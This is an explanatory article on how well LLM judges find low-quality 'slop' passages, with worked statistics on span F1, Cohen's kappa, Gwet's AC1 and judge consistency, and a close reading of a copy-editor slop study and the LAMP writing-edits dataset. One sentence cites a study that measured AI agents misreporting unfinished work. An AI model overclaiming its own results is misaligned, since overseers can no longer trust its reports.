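# How reliably large language models find low-quality passages in text

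## How a model's marking of passages is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them mainly to write and to look things up, but the models can also assess writing, and those used this way are usually called LLM judges. Researchers and companies rely on judges to compare chatbots, grade summaries and check translations because a judge can go through thousands of texts in the time an editor needs for a few.

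A verdict on the whole text is often not enough, because an editor wants to know which sentence is false, which paragraph is padding or which phrase is mistranslated. The judge then returns a list of spans, which are continuous stretches of text from a word to several sentences long. Marking spans, usually with a category and sometimes a severity for each, is called span annotation, and people did it by hand long before language models could. Researchers test a model's marks by comparing them with those of human readers. Some defects have a right answer, such as a number that differs from the source. Others depend more on the reader, such as "slop", which is text that readers find low in quality, generic or useless, usually because it seems machine-made. The experiments are similar for both kinds of defect, but the same score can mean quite different things depending on the kind.

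### Labelling, scoring and extracting

Two of the three jobs that researchers give LLM judges are labelling and scoring. In labelling, the judge reads a whole text and puts it in a category, such as slop or not slop. In scoring, it gives the text a number. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared several scoring prompts (the instructions given to the model). The simplest asks for a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The most detailed names a criterion, such as how logical a story is, and describes what each score means.

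In extraction, the judge lists the faulty spans. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) defines the task formally. The judge receives a text, guidelines and sometimes a source, such as the original of a translation. It returns a set of annotations, each with a start, an end, a category and, optionally, a reason. The number of annotations is not fixed in advance and can range from zero to dozens.

Extraction is the hardest of these tasks because the judge has to notice the defect, locate it and name it, and can fail at any of these steps. It may mark the right sentence under the wrong category, or report repetition but mark a paragraph that repeats nothing. Luck helps much less in extraction than in labeling a whole article. A judge can correctly label an article as slop for a bad reason, but a text of 1,000 characters contains 500,500 different spans, so a judge that marks at random will almost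 never hit the exact one.

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model must both find and classify passages by generating text, so it has to express a position in words or numbers. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) asked four models to quote each faulty span and give its start and end positions. For every model, at least 80% of the positions pointed to text other than the words quoted. Using these positions would have recorded counting errors as errors of judgment, so the researchers discarded them, searched for the quoted words and took the first match. This method works unless a phrase occurs more than once, in which case it may mark the wrong occurrence.

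### The usual experiment

Most experiments follow the same pattern. Researchers collect texts and write guidelines that define each category of defect. They train annotators, often with a practice round and a discussion of disagreements, and then have at least two people mark the same texts independently. These marks become the reference annotation. The researchers then give the model the same texts and guidelines, either without examples (zero-shot prompting) or with a few worked examples (few-shot prompting), and score its marks against the reference. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, for example, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) hired professional copy-editors, met with them after a pilot round to settle what terms such as "fluency" covered, and later gave the models the full guide the editors had used.

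Giving the model the annotators' guidelines makes the comparison fair, but the guidelines may have little effect on its scores. Murugadoss and colleagues measured how closely the scores from different prompts tracked human scores, using a correlation that runs from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.414 with a plain request for a score, 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion, and 0.469 when it also described all five score levels. Some smaller models gained more from the description, and all of these models are now old. A model given the guidelines could still be applying a general notion of good writing where a human annotator would apply the guidelines.

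Researchers also have to combine several people's marks into one reference, often by majority vote. *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well judges find cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot answers, uses a stricter procedure. Two native speakers and two LLM judges mark each answer, human validators then review every mark, and a span stays in the reference only if all the validators call it an error. Because the models also contribute marks, the reference can include errors that both native speakers missed on first reading. However, it leaves out defects that the validators disagree about. Marking one of these counts as a false alarm, and a judge's score reflects only how it handles clear-cut errors.

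The way a test handles failed outputs can make a model look better than it is. Almaghout and colleagues excluded every passage on which at least one model returned an annotation that their software could not read, which removed between 1.1% and 7.3% of passages, depending on the dataset. They had a good reason, which was to compare all the models on the same passages, but someone who uses a judge in practice has to deal with those failures.

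### Scoring a marked span

Suppose a human annotator marks 40 characters of a paragraph as padding. The model marks 60 characters, and 30 of them fall inside the human's span. Precision is the share of what the judge marked that the reference also marks: 30/60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of what the reference marks that the judge also marked: 30/40, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

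F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays near the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by marking everything. If the paragraph had 1,000 characters and the model marked them all, recall would be 1.00, precision 0.04 and F1 about 0.08.

These are character-level scores, so they depend on exactly where a marked span starts and ends. Span-overlap scores are more lenient. In the version that Almaghout and colleagues use, a marked span is correct if it shares at least one character with a reference span, so the model in the example would score 1.00 on precision, recall and F1. The character-level score is the better guide if a program will delete whatever the model marks, because a mark that starts ten characters early would remove good text. The early start matters little if an editor will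 reread the whole sentence anyway.

Lenient matching also favours long spans, which are more likely to overlap other spans by chance. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, when they compared LLM judges with people from five African communities. Both had marked passages in AI-generated stories that were relevant to how well the story fitted the community's life. The typical human span was three tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the typical judge's span eight, so common words such as "the" and "my" produced matches between unrelated passages. The researchers therefore counted a match only when the two spans had the same category and shared more than half the tokens of the shorter one. Under that rule the judges' F1 was 0.22, compared with 0.09 when the wording had to match exactly and 0.46 when only the category had to match.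 Because the same marks produced all three scores, an F1 for extraction is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

### Agreement on labels and scores

Whole-text labels avoid disputes about where a passage begins and ends, but two raters can often agree on them by chance. Suppose a human labels 34 of 100 articles as slop, a model labels 8, and 3 articles are on both lists. These proportions resemble those of Shaib and colleagues, whose annotators called 34% of texts slop while GPT-5 called 8% slop. The human and the model agree on the 3 articles that both call slop and the 61 that neither does, so raw agreement is 64%, even though the model missed 31 of the 34 articles the human labeled as slop.

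Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for luck, and they share one form:

coefficient = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the raw agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficient is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when p equals e. The statistics differ only in how they estimate e.

For kappa, e is the rate at which the two raters would agree if each handed out labels at random while keeping to its own proportions. The human says slop 34% of the time and the model 8%:

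e = 0.34 × 0.08 + 0.66 × 0.92 = 0.634
kappa = (0.640 − 0.634) / (1 − 0.634) ≈ 0.015

For AC1, one first averages the two raters' rates of saying slop. Writing q for that average, here 0.21:

e = 2q(1 − q) = 2 × 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.332
AC1 = (0.640 − 0.332) / (1 − 0.332) ≈ 0.46

On the same 100 articles, kappa is close to zero, while AC1 is at a level many readers would take for moderate agreement. They differ because, as a category becomes rare, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises and AC1's falls. If two raters each label articles as slop at rate q, kappa's estimate is 1 − 2q(1 − q) and AC1's is 2q(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.5. At q = 0.05, kappa's is 0.905 and AC1's is 0.095, so raters who agree on 92 of 100 articles get a kappa of 0.16 and an AC1 of 0.91.

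The case for AC1 rests on examples where kappa seems far too low. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) studied pairs of clinicians who diagnosed personality disorders. One pair agreed on nine of ten patients, and only one of the two clinicians found a dependent personality disorder in the tenth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The paper, which Gwet co-wrote, recommends AC1 as the more stable measure. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* also advises researchers to consider AC1 when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, as it easily does in slop studies.

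AC1 has a serious weakness as a measure of a model's judgment, though. If the model in the example had never called anything slop, raw agreement would rise to 66%, because the human passed 66 articles. Kappa would be exactly 0, which is fair because the model would not be distinguishing between articles. AC1 would rise to 0.53, even though the original model found three slop articles and this one would find none.

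| | Model flags 8 articles, 3 of them correctly | Model flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 64% | 66% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.015 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Precision | 0.38 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0 |

When a category is rare, AC1 can be high only because both raters seldom marked it, and kappa can be low because the data are too sparse to show much. Reporting both is sensible, as Shaib and colleagues do, but recall is often more informative than either.

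Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction to any number of raters and to scores as well as labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In his smallest example, two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into two classes and agree on six. Chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement, so alpha is only 0.095. For numerical scores, alpha usually weights each disagreement by the square of the difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. The estimate of chance agreement uses everyone's pooled answers, so alpha also falls when a judge uses a category much less often than people do, which is why the table contains negative values. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good agreement and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative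 conclusions.

Percentage agreement and a chance-corrected figure such as kappa may also rest on different items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a benchmark where people pick the better of two chatbot answers or declare a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 85% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which would explain only part of it if the three verdicts were equally common. Chance agreement would then be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The percentage also leaves out the items that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

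### Why people are the yardstick

An F1 of 0.40 against a human reference could be dismal or excellent. It depends on what a second person would score on the same texts, and for that reason careful studies report inter-annotator agreement, how far the people give the same marks as one another. Almaghout and colleagues build the comparison into their measure. Where the same translation had been through several independent rounds of human marking, they computed alpha among the humans, then swapped the model in for one human at a time and averaged the results. If alpha holds up after the swap, the model fits the group about as well as another person would. (A formal statistical test for replacing annotators rests on a similar idea.)

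A model that disagrees with human annotators is probably wrong when the annotators agree closely with each other, but its disagreement is much weaker evidence of error when they don't, even if the defects are real. If a text has ten true defects and each annotator finds five of them, independently and without false alarms, two annotators would agree at an F1 of about 0.50. A flawless judge that marked all ten would score only 0.67 against either annotator, because half its correct marks would count as errors. A model that marked only the five defects one annotator found would score 1.00 against that annotator.

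Annotators may agree little because they overlook passages or because they hold different standards, in which case no single correct set of marks exists. An agreement score cannot distinguish these causes. Ochieng and colleagues counted 6,056 distinct passages that their participants had marked as true to their community's life. More than one person had marked the identical passage in only 16.8% of cases, or 27.3% when partial overlap counted. The participants were judging their own culture after a week of practice, and some of the difference surely reflects what each of them cared about. A model that scores badly against such a reference may be missing what people see, or its marks may differ from theirs much as theirs differ from one another's. Finding out which requires examining the marks more closely, for instance by asking the annotators whether they accept the model's marks once they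 see them.

### The same answer and the right answer

A judge is consistent if it gives the same answer each time it is given the same text, and valid if that answer is right. Inconsistency limits validity. If two runs give different yes-or-no labels to 10% of texts, one of the runs is wrong on each of those texts, so their average error rate is at least 5%. But a consistent judge can still be invalid, since one that never calls anything slop is perfectly consistent and misses all the slop.

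Norman and colleagues measured both properties in March and April 2026, in a study of about 541,000 judgments. They had 16 judges decide each comparison three to five times. They set the temperature (which controls randomness in choosing each next word) to zero and turned off the storage of earlier responses so that every rerun was computed afresh. A judge's agreement with itself averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items with objectively correct answers.

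Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable judge, at 0.992, but also the most biased by position. Every pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an impartial judge would have picked each position half the time. Qwen picked one position about 69% of the time, so part of its consistency came from favoring that position regardless of content. Its kappa with the correct answers on JudgeBench was 0.289, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices were almost unaffected by position. Norman and colleagues suppressed the intermediate reasoning of seven models that normally work through a problem before answering, so those models might behave differently in ordinary use.

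Setting a model's temperature to zero should make its verdicts identical on every run, but some still change. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four LLM judges ten times each on three benchmarks through Google's cloud service. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 5%, and the least stable judge up to 9.7%. The likely cause is that servers process many requests together and round their arithmetic slightly differently each time, though Ayyagari did not test this. The changes were concentrated in close calls. Among the items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, the flip rate was about 40%. Over hundreds of items the changes largely cancelled out, and Gemini ranked the same models at the top in all ten runs, but a writer who asks a judge about a single paragraph doesn't benefit from this averaging.

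Other measurements of how consistently models repeat their judgments vary with the task and the criterion. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6% when judges choose between two answers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times whether AI agents had misreported unfinished work, and it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of 774 cases. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), two judges scored the same summaries repeatedly, and their scores were consistent for coherence but very inconsistent for fluency. A more consistent judge is not necessarily a better one. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models, and the one that repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time tracked human ratings less well than the one that did so 92.3% of the time.

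Fewer studies rerun span annotation, and there the contrast between a model's consistency and its agreement with people is sharper. Ochieng and colleagues ran their judge three times under identical settings, and the runs matched one another at an average F1 of 0.78. Pairs of human participants matched at 0.42, and the judges' marks matched the human reference at the 0.22 mentioned above. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the reference was a majority vote while the human figure compares people two at a time. The marked passages were also ones that suited the culture, not faults. Still, a user who reran that judge to check its work would have seen mostly the same passages marked again, even though more than three-quarters of the judges' marks had no counterpart in the human reference by the half-overlap rule.

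## Low-quality AI text in news articles and search answers

People were complaining about AI slop well before anyone had defined it precisely enough to measure. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib and colleagues asked people who work with text what they meant by the word and turned the answers into a list of defects. Professional copy-editors then marked those defects in 250 machine-written texts, and language models were given the same task. The models agreed poorly with the editors, but the editors also agreed poorly with one another on several of the same questions, which makes the models' scores harder to interpret.

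### What counts as slop

The survey had 19 respondents: six in natural language processing, five writers, three in machine learning, two engineers, two linguists and a philosopher. Most had at least three years of experience. One respondent reserved the word "slop" for "brazen publishing" of text that needed heavy editing and wastes the reader's time. Another complained about the stock transitions that pupils learn for school essays. Respondents also recognised slop in human writing, such as marketing copy, though one thought rough notes and student drafts could be useful steps towards something better.

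The researchers used these answers to build a taxonomy of seven codes, grouped under three themes. One theme, information utility, covers density and relevance. A passage fails on density when it uses many words to give little information, like an opening about "today's fast-paced modern world" that could introduce any subject. It fails on relevance when it doesn't serve the question or the article. The editors' guide gives the example of someone asking how to improve a marathon time and being told that running is good for the heart. Among the real texts, all three editors marked a passage about Roman physicians repairing injured gladiators as irrelevant.

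Information quality covers factuality and bias. All three editors marked a quotation comparing climate change to steroids, which was falsely attributed to a real Princeton climate scientist. Bias includes one-sided claims, such as saying that a year's economic policies were "universally beneficial". It also includes writing that stays detached where the reader expects a view, such as a film review that reports only the budget and the star rating.

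The third theme, style quality, has three codes. Structure covers repetition and formulaic writing. All the editors marked an article that mentions a "secret" code printed beneath the sell-by date and later repeats where to find it. Coherence covers how ideas are ordered and connected. The guide's example of incoherent writing is a group of sentences about polar bears, ice cream and winter sports that have only temperature in common. Tone, the broadest code, covers unsuitable formality, needless jargon, wordiness and unnatural phrasing, as in "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry."

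The codes overlap, so a padded sentence that repeats the previous one in stiff language could fall under density, structure or tone. Under the guide, editors could give a span several codes, but when in doubt they were supposed to choose the one that best captured the main problem. Two editors could therefore dislike the same sentence for the same reason and still record it differently.

### The texts and the editors

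The 150 news articles came from a dataset that Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer made for research on recognising AI writing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote the articles using headlines of real articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Four smaller models wrote the 100 search answers using queries and relevant web passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the texts may not have the same faults as today's output.

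The three editors were native English speakers from North America with 15 to 30 years of professional experience. After the pilot round and discussion, they read each text in full and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether it was slop. Then they highlighted passages, gave each one a code, and rated how annoying it was from 1 (needs complete rewriting) to 5 (a minor issue). Under the guide, a text was not slop just because it read as machine-written, and a text with sloppy passages could still pass overall. The verdict therefore depends on both which faults an editor sees and how many the editor will tolerate.

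### How far the editors agreed

The editors called 34% of texts slop on average, but they agreed on which ones only about as often as chance would produce. Cohen's kappa between pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 across all the texts. In the news articles alone, kappa was −0.15 for editors A1 and A2, 0.06 for A2 and A3, and 0.29 for A1 and A3. Gwet's AC1 for the same pairs was 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42.

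Agreement on the individual codes varied more, at least by AC1. The table shows the averages that Shaib and colleagues report for news. Its last column appears to count articles in which at least one editor used the code.

| Code | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Articles with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.16 | 0.45 | 59.1% |
| Relevance | 0.14 | 0.22 | 68.2% |
| Factuality | 0.23 | 0.76 | 29.5% |
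| Bias | 0.11 | 0.67 | 38.6% |
| Structure | 0.11 | 0.51 | 52.3% |
| Coherence | 0.13 | 0.39 | 59.1% |
| Tone | −0.11 | 0.20 | 50.0% |

Factuality and bias have the highest AC1. One might expect this of factuality, since a claim is usually either true or false, but these are also the rarest codes, and AC1 tends to be high for rare categories. The researchers also published agreement figures for each pair of editors, which are detailed enough to work out the underlying counts. The figures fit a set of 44 texts, with each editor reporting a factual problem in six. A1 and A2 agreed on four of their six texts, but A3 agreed with each of them on only one. The AC1 for A1 and A3 is still 0.70, because neither reported a factual problem in 33 of the 44 texts.

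The same arithmetic explains the low agreement on density and structure. A3 used the density code in 24 of the 44 texts, against three for A1 and two for A2. For structure the counts are 33, five and eight. A3 simply marked more: 10.2 spans per text over the whole collection, compared with 4.8 for A1 and 3.1 for A2. In meetings about these differences the editors discussed their decisions, and Shaib and colleagues put the divergence down to editing style. (The pairwise figures for structure and tone do not average to the values in the table, so those two rows deserve less trust than the rest.)

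The editors A1 and A2 applied the codes most similarly, but on the news articles they agreed about the overall verdict less often than chance would predict. Two editors can evidently see much the same faults in an article and still disagree on whether the article is slop.

The editors appeared to agree far more on which passages to mark than on the verdict. When the researchers treated one editor's marks as the reference for another's, precision was between 0.65 and 0.80, depending on the pair. These figures are inflated for two reasons. First, a text in which neither editor marked anything counts as a precision of 1.0. Suppose two editors both leave 40% of texts blank and reach a precision of 0.50 on the others. Their average is then 0.70, even though half of what one of them marked had no counterpart in the other's marks. Second, precision ignores what an editor missed. A2, who marked about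 three spans per text, could score well against A3, who marked about ten, while missing most of what A3 found. The true overlap between the editors' marks is therefore probably well below 0.65 to 0.80, though it may still be much higher than their agreement on the verdict.

### Which faults went with the verdict

The researchers fitted statistical models that used the codes to predict whether an editor would call a text slop. In news, density, relevance and bias were significant predictors. Editors tended to call an article slop if it was padded, wandered off the subject or framed it badly. In search answers, the strongest predictors were factuality and structure. Someone asking a question wants a correct, well-organised answer and cares less about polished prose. The answers were also short, which left less room for padding and made its effect harder to detect.

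The editors also differed in which codes were significantly associated with their verdicts. For A1, these were density, relevance, factuality and bias. Only density was significant for A2, and no code was for A3, who used the codes so freely that their presence did little to predict the verdict. All three leaned towards density, and the researchers conclude that the editors treated wordiness as a core sign of slop but gave different weight to other faults, such as factual errors, bias and incoherence.

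The editors gave their verdict before they marked the faults, so some of the marks may be justifications for that verdict rather than reasons for it. A reader who dislikes an article for other reasons will look harder for padding in it.

### Models asked for a verdict

Shaib and colleagues gave the yes-or-no question to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, meaning it was trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. They prompted each model to act as a careful copy-editor, gave it the definition of slop with the codes and examples, and asked for a 0 or a 1.

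| Judge | Texts called slop | Precision | Recall | Cohen's kappa with editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

All three models passed most of the texts that the editors rejected, and Shaib and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at detecting slop. That is a fair description of the models' usefulness, since an editor who relied on GPT-5 would have let nearly nine in ten sloppy texts through.

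Chance could easily explain the models' precision scores. The editors counted 34% of the texts as slop, so a program that flagged texts at random would have a precision of about 0.34. If GPT-5 judged all 250 texts, it flagged about 20 and was right about seven or eight of them, while random flagging would have been right about seven. The other two models flagged even fewer texts, so their scores could easily be due to chance too. Elsewhere, the study puts the share of slop at 25% in news and 27% in search answers. At those rates, random flagging would get about five of the 20 right, and GPT-5's lead of two or three texts would still be weak evidence of skill.

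DeepSeek-V3's reported figures are inconsistent. If it flags 3% of texts with a precision of 0.25, it correctly flags about two of the roughly 85 sloppy texts. That gives a recall of about 0.02, but the reported recall is 0.08. Averaging over editors or over the two kinds of text might explain the difference.

The kappa values, however, don't show that the models are worse at this than another editor would be. The editors' own kappas lie between −0.12 and 0.11, and all three models fall inside that range. The models differ from the editors in how rarely they flag a text, which by itself limits their kappa. A judge that flags 8% of texts, when the editors flag 34%, could not exceed 0.29 even if every text it flagged were slop. The models may flag few texts because they have a high threshold, more than because they can't tell good text from bad. The experiment could have distinguished these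 explanations by having the models score the texts or rank them by quality, because a model with a high threshold but sound judgment would still place the sloppy texts near the bottom.

A statistical model that combined simpler tools did somewhat better than the language models. The researchers fitted it to predict the editors' verdict from existing automatic measures that correspond to some of the codes. These included the number of words, a readability formula, the share of opinionated words, and how far a compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. In an earlier version of the paper, the model's average precision over all possible thresholds was 0.52 in news and 0.55 in search answers, about twice what guessing would give. GPT-5 did not come close to doubling the guessing rate. But the statistical model had learned from the editors' verdicts, whereas the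 language models had only the guide. The statistical model also had no reliable measure of relevance, coherence or tone, three of the five codes that predicted slop over the whole collection.

The other comparison was with a writing-quality reward model, a language model trained on professional writers' edits to score passages. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a co-author of the slop study, had earlier trained it with other colleagues. Its scores correlated with the slop verdict at 0.25 in news and 0.15 in search answers, and with the number of spans the editors marked at 0.48 in news and 0.19 in search answers. In news, the scores seem to track accumulated faults in the prose better than they predict whether an editor will call the passage slop. The weak correlations for search answers make sense, because factual errors matter most there and a passage can be well written but wrong.

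### Models asked for the passages

For extraction, GPT-5 received a paragraph and the guide and returned verbatim quotations with a short explanation. The researchers ran it with no worked examples and with one, three and five, then scored its marks by character. Their table of results gives these figures:

| Worked examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| One | 0.14 | 0.11 |
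| Three | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Five | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The text that accompanies the table gives different figures, with precision at 0.08 and recall at 0.12 without examples, and 0.13 and 0.19 with five. The October 2026 version still contains this discrepancy. By the table, five examples made no useful difference, but by the text they raised F1 from about 0.10 to 0.15. Recall divided by precision gives the amount of text the model marked relative to the reference. This ratio is about 0.8 in the table and 1.5 in the text, so the two sets of figures must come from different runs or different references. In both sets, more than four-fifths of what GPT-5 marked lay outside the editors' marks.

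GPT-5's precision of 0.14 may be only slightly better than chance. A program that marked random stretches of text would have a precision equal to the share of the text that the editors marked. Each editor marked an average of six spans of 17 tokens, or roughly 100 tokens per text, and more in news, since search answers had fewer and shorter spans. In a news article of 1,000 tokens, random marking would have a precision of at least 0.10.

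The prompt may partly explain the low agreement with the editors. It specified "the minimal set of short verbatim spans", while the editors had marked whole sentences and sometimes longer stretches. It also shortened the guide's definitions and left out the entry on wordiness, which the guide treats as an aspect of tone. But asking for few, short spans should mainly reduce recall, by making the model mark too little. GPT-5 marked between 0.8 and 1.5 times as much text as was marked in the reference, but mostly in other places.

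o3-mini did about as well when the researchers scored it by word instead of by character, with a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.13. Worked examples barely changed what either model marked. o3-mini's marks with five examples matched its marks with none at an F1 of 0.63, and for GPT-5 the corresponding figures were 0.65 to 0.67. Both models matched their own earlier marks far better than they matched the editors, as Ochieng and colleagues' judge did with passages that suited a culture.

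GPT-5's score of 0.14 is not directly comparable with the editors' 0.65 to 0.80 because the two were calculated differently. For the editors, the researchers scored each text separately, gave full marks when both editors had left a text blank, and averaged the results. For the models, the published procedure joins all the texts and computes one precision over the marked characters, so a text with no marks contributes nothing. The editors' method would raise GPT-5's score for every clean text it left unmarked, while the models' method would probably put the editors well below 0.65. The gap might still be large if both were scored the same way, but its size is unknown.

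### One code at a time

The researchers also tried GPT-5 on each code separately, giving it only the relevant part of the guide and calling it several times per article. With this setup, it found some kind of fault in almost every text, whereas it had earlier called only 8% of texts slop.

| Code | Articles marked by editors | Articles marked by GPT-5 | Spans per article, editors | Spans per article, GPT-5 |
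|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 32% | 100% | 0.46 | 2.00 |
| Relevance | 27% | 91% | 0.73 | 1.68 |
| Factuality | 23% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Bias | 14% | 91% | 0.14 | 1.55 |
| Structure | 55% | 68% | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Coherence | 32% | 82% | 2.46 | 1.55 |
| Tone | 56% | 77% | 1.79 | 1.48 |

GPT-5 returned an average of 1.3 to 2.0 spans per article for every code, while the editors' averages ranged from 0.14 for bias to 2.46 for coherence. When asked to find bias, the model apparently marks a sentence or two whether or not a reader would object to any. This lowers its precision. Even if GPT-5 had marked every article in which the editors found bias, those articles would make up only 15% of the ones it marked.

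The editors and GPT-5 also marked spans of different lengths, most of all for structure, where the editors' spans averaged 294 characters and GPT-5's averaged 55. To show repetition, an editor may need to highlight everything from the first occurrence to the second, while GPT-5 tended to mark a phrase. GPT-5 could therefore have found the same problem as an editor and still scored low on character-level recall.

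GPT-5 was lenient when asked whether a whole text was slop but severe when asked about one fault at a time. This weakens the simplest explanation of the yes-or-no results, that the models are too lenient about machine-written prose. GPT-5's threshold depended heavily on how the task was worded, so the number of faults such a judge marks is poor evidence of how bad a text is.

### The reasons the models gave

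A mark is more useful if the model's explanation for it is sound. The models did not reliably name the codes in their explanations, so the researchers counted the three-word phrases that recurred in o3-mini's explanations for news articles and sorted the most common ones by code. Most were about density, meaning filler and low information content, which o3-mini mentioned far more often than the editors used that code. It seldom mentioned coherence, tone, bias, relevance or factuality.

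The method probably exaggerates o3-mini's apparent focus on padding. Complaints about padding can use the same words for any article, so those words rank high in a phrase count. Complaints about coherence or facts have to mention what is incoherent or false, so their wording changes from text to text. The prompt also asked for one explanation for the whole set of quotations, which makes it impossible to check the reason for any single mark. The editors also disagreed about density. A3 used the density code in more than half of the 44 shared texts, so o3-mini's focus on padding is closer to A3's marking than to A1's or A2's.

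It is also unclear whether examples help. Shaib and colleagues write in one appendix that more examples brought o3-mini's explanations closer to the human ones, but in another that examples made no significant difference. In both, they report that the passages the model selected stayed much the same, so any improvement was limited to its explanations.

In the one-code test, several of the most common phrases in GPT-5's explanations are favourable. "The article stays focused" occurs 56 times and "no clear factual inaccuracies" 49 times. Yet in the same test GPT-5 marked relevance problems in 91% of articles and factual problems in 73%. It may have praised an article in general and then listed exceptions. A program that collected the quotations and discarded the explanations would treat those exceptions as full defects.

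### A small model trained on the editors' marks

A much smaller model achieved the best results on extraction. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, and fine-tuned it on the editors' spans and a larger model's explanations of them. They also added passages from a collection of professional writers' edits, after matching its categories to their own codes. On texts it had not seen, the model reached a precision of 0.33, a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.26, about twice GPT-5's F1. (The summary table again differs, with a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30.) On examples that contained slop, precision rose to 0.48. The model returned no spans for 44% of its inputs.

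A small model trained on the editors' marks doubled GPT-5's score on new texts. Training would not have helped if the marks were only noise, so some of them follow a pattern. GPT-5 did not learn that pattern from the guide or from five examples.

The small model may have become better at recognising empty prose, or it may have learned these editors' habits, such as how much they mark and where they tend to start a span. If the three editors marked equal numbers of texts, A3 supplied more than half of the spans, so A3's habits would have influenced the model most. Testing the model on texts marked by other editors would help to distinguish between these explanations. Even at its best, the model missed at least 70% of the text that the editors had marked, and the editors had not marked about two-thirds of the text that it marked.

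The newest judge in the experiment, GPT-5, was released in 2025. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun with models released this year, although the October revision added new analyses of GPT-5 and o3-mini. Later papers study other aspects of slop. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) counts surface patterns in the writing of 18 models but does not test any of them as judges, and *Science or Slop?* (2026) measures recurring weaknesses in research papers. Newer models may well mark slop better than GPT-5 did, but a rerun against the same labels could not show much improvement in the yes-or-no verdict, because the three editors did not consistently agree on it. The marked passages would make a better test if the researchers scored the editors and the models in the same way.

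## Flaws that professional writers edit out of AI prose

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 professional writers trained in university creative writing programmes to improve paragraphs by language models. In this earlier experiment, the writers rewrote or deleted each passage they objected to, whereas the copy-editors in the slop study only had to highlight faults. For every edit, the researchers recorded the original span, its replacement and the kind of fault. They later used this collection, LAMP ("Language model Authored, Manually Polished"), to test judges and to train one.

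### What the writers changed

The researchers started from published writing, about three-quarters of it fiction from the *New Yorker* and the rest travel writing, food writing, advice and personal essays. GPT-4o turned each human paragraph into a question. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then each answered about a third of the questions in paragraphs of about 200 words. The researchers instructed the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, so LAMP contains the faults that remained despite this instruction.

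Eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs and described the faults in their own words. The researchers merged their 50 labels into seven categories:

| Category | Model's text | Writer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | The sky "seemed to hover" between dawn and dusk | The sky "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | One sentence covers a drinker's louder laughter and slurred words | Several short sentences |
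| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | An expressway is "a concrete behemoth" with shadows over a "desolate landscape" | It "cast a long shadow" |
| Cliché | Loneliness "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "This time, though, she was alone." |
| Purple prose | Sobs emerge from a "deep well of unspoken expectations" | Four sentences that begin "She cried" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | A doctor's "fall from grace" begins with whispered concerns | A list of the injuries he could treat |
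| Tense inconsistency | Snowflakes "began to drift" down | They "drifted" down |

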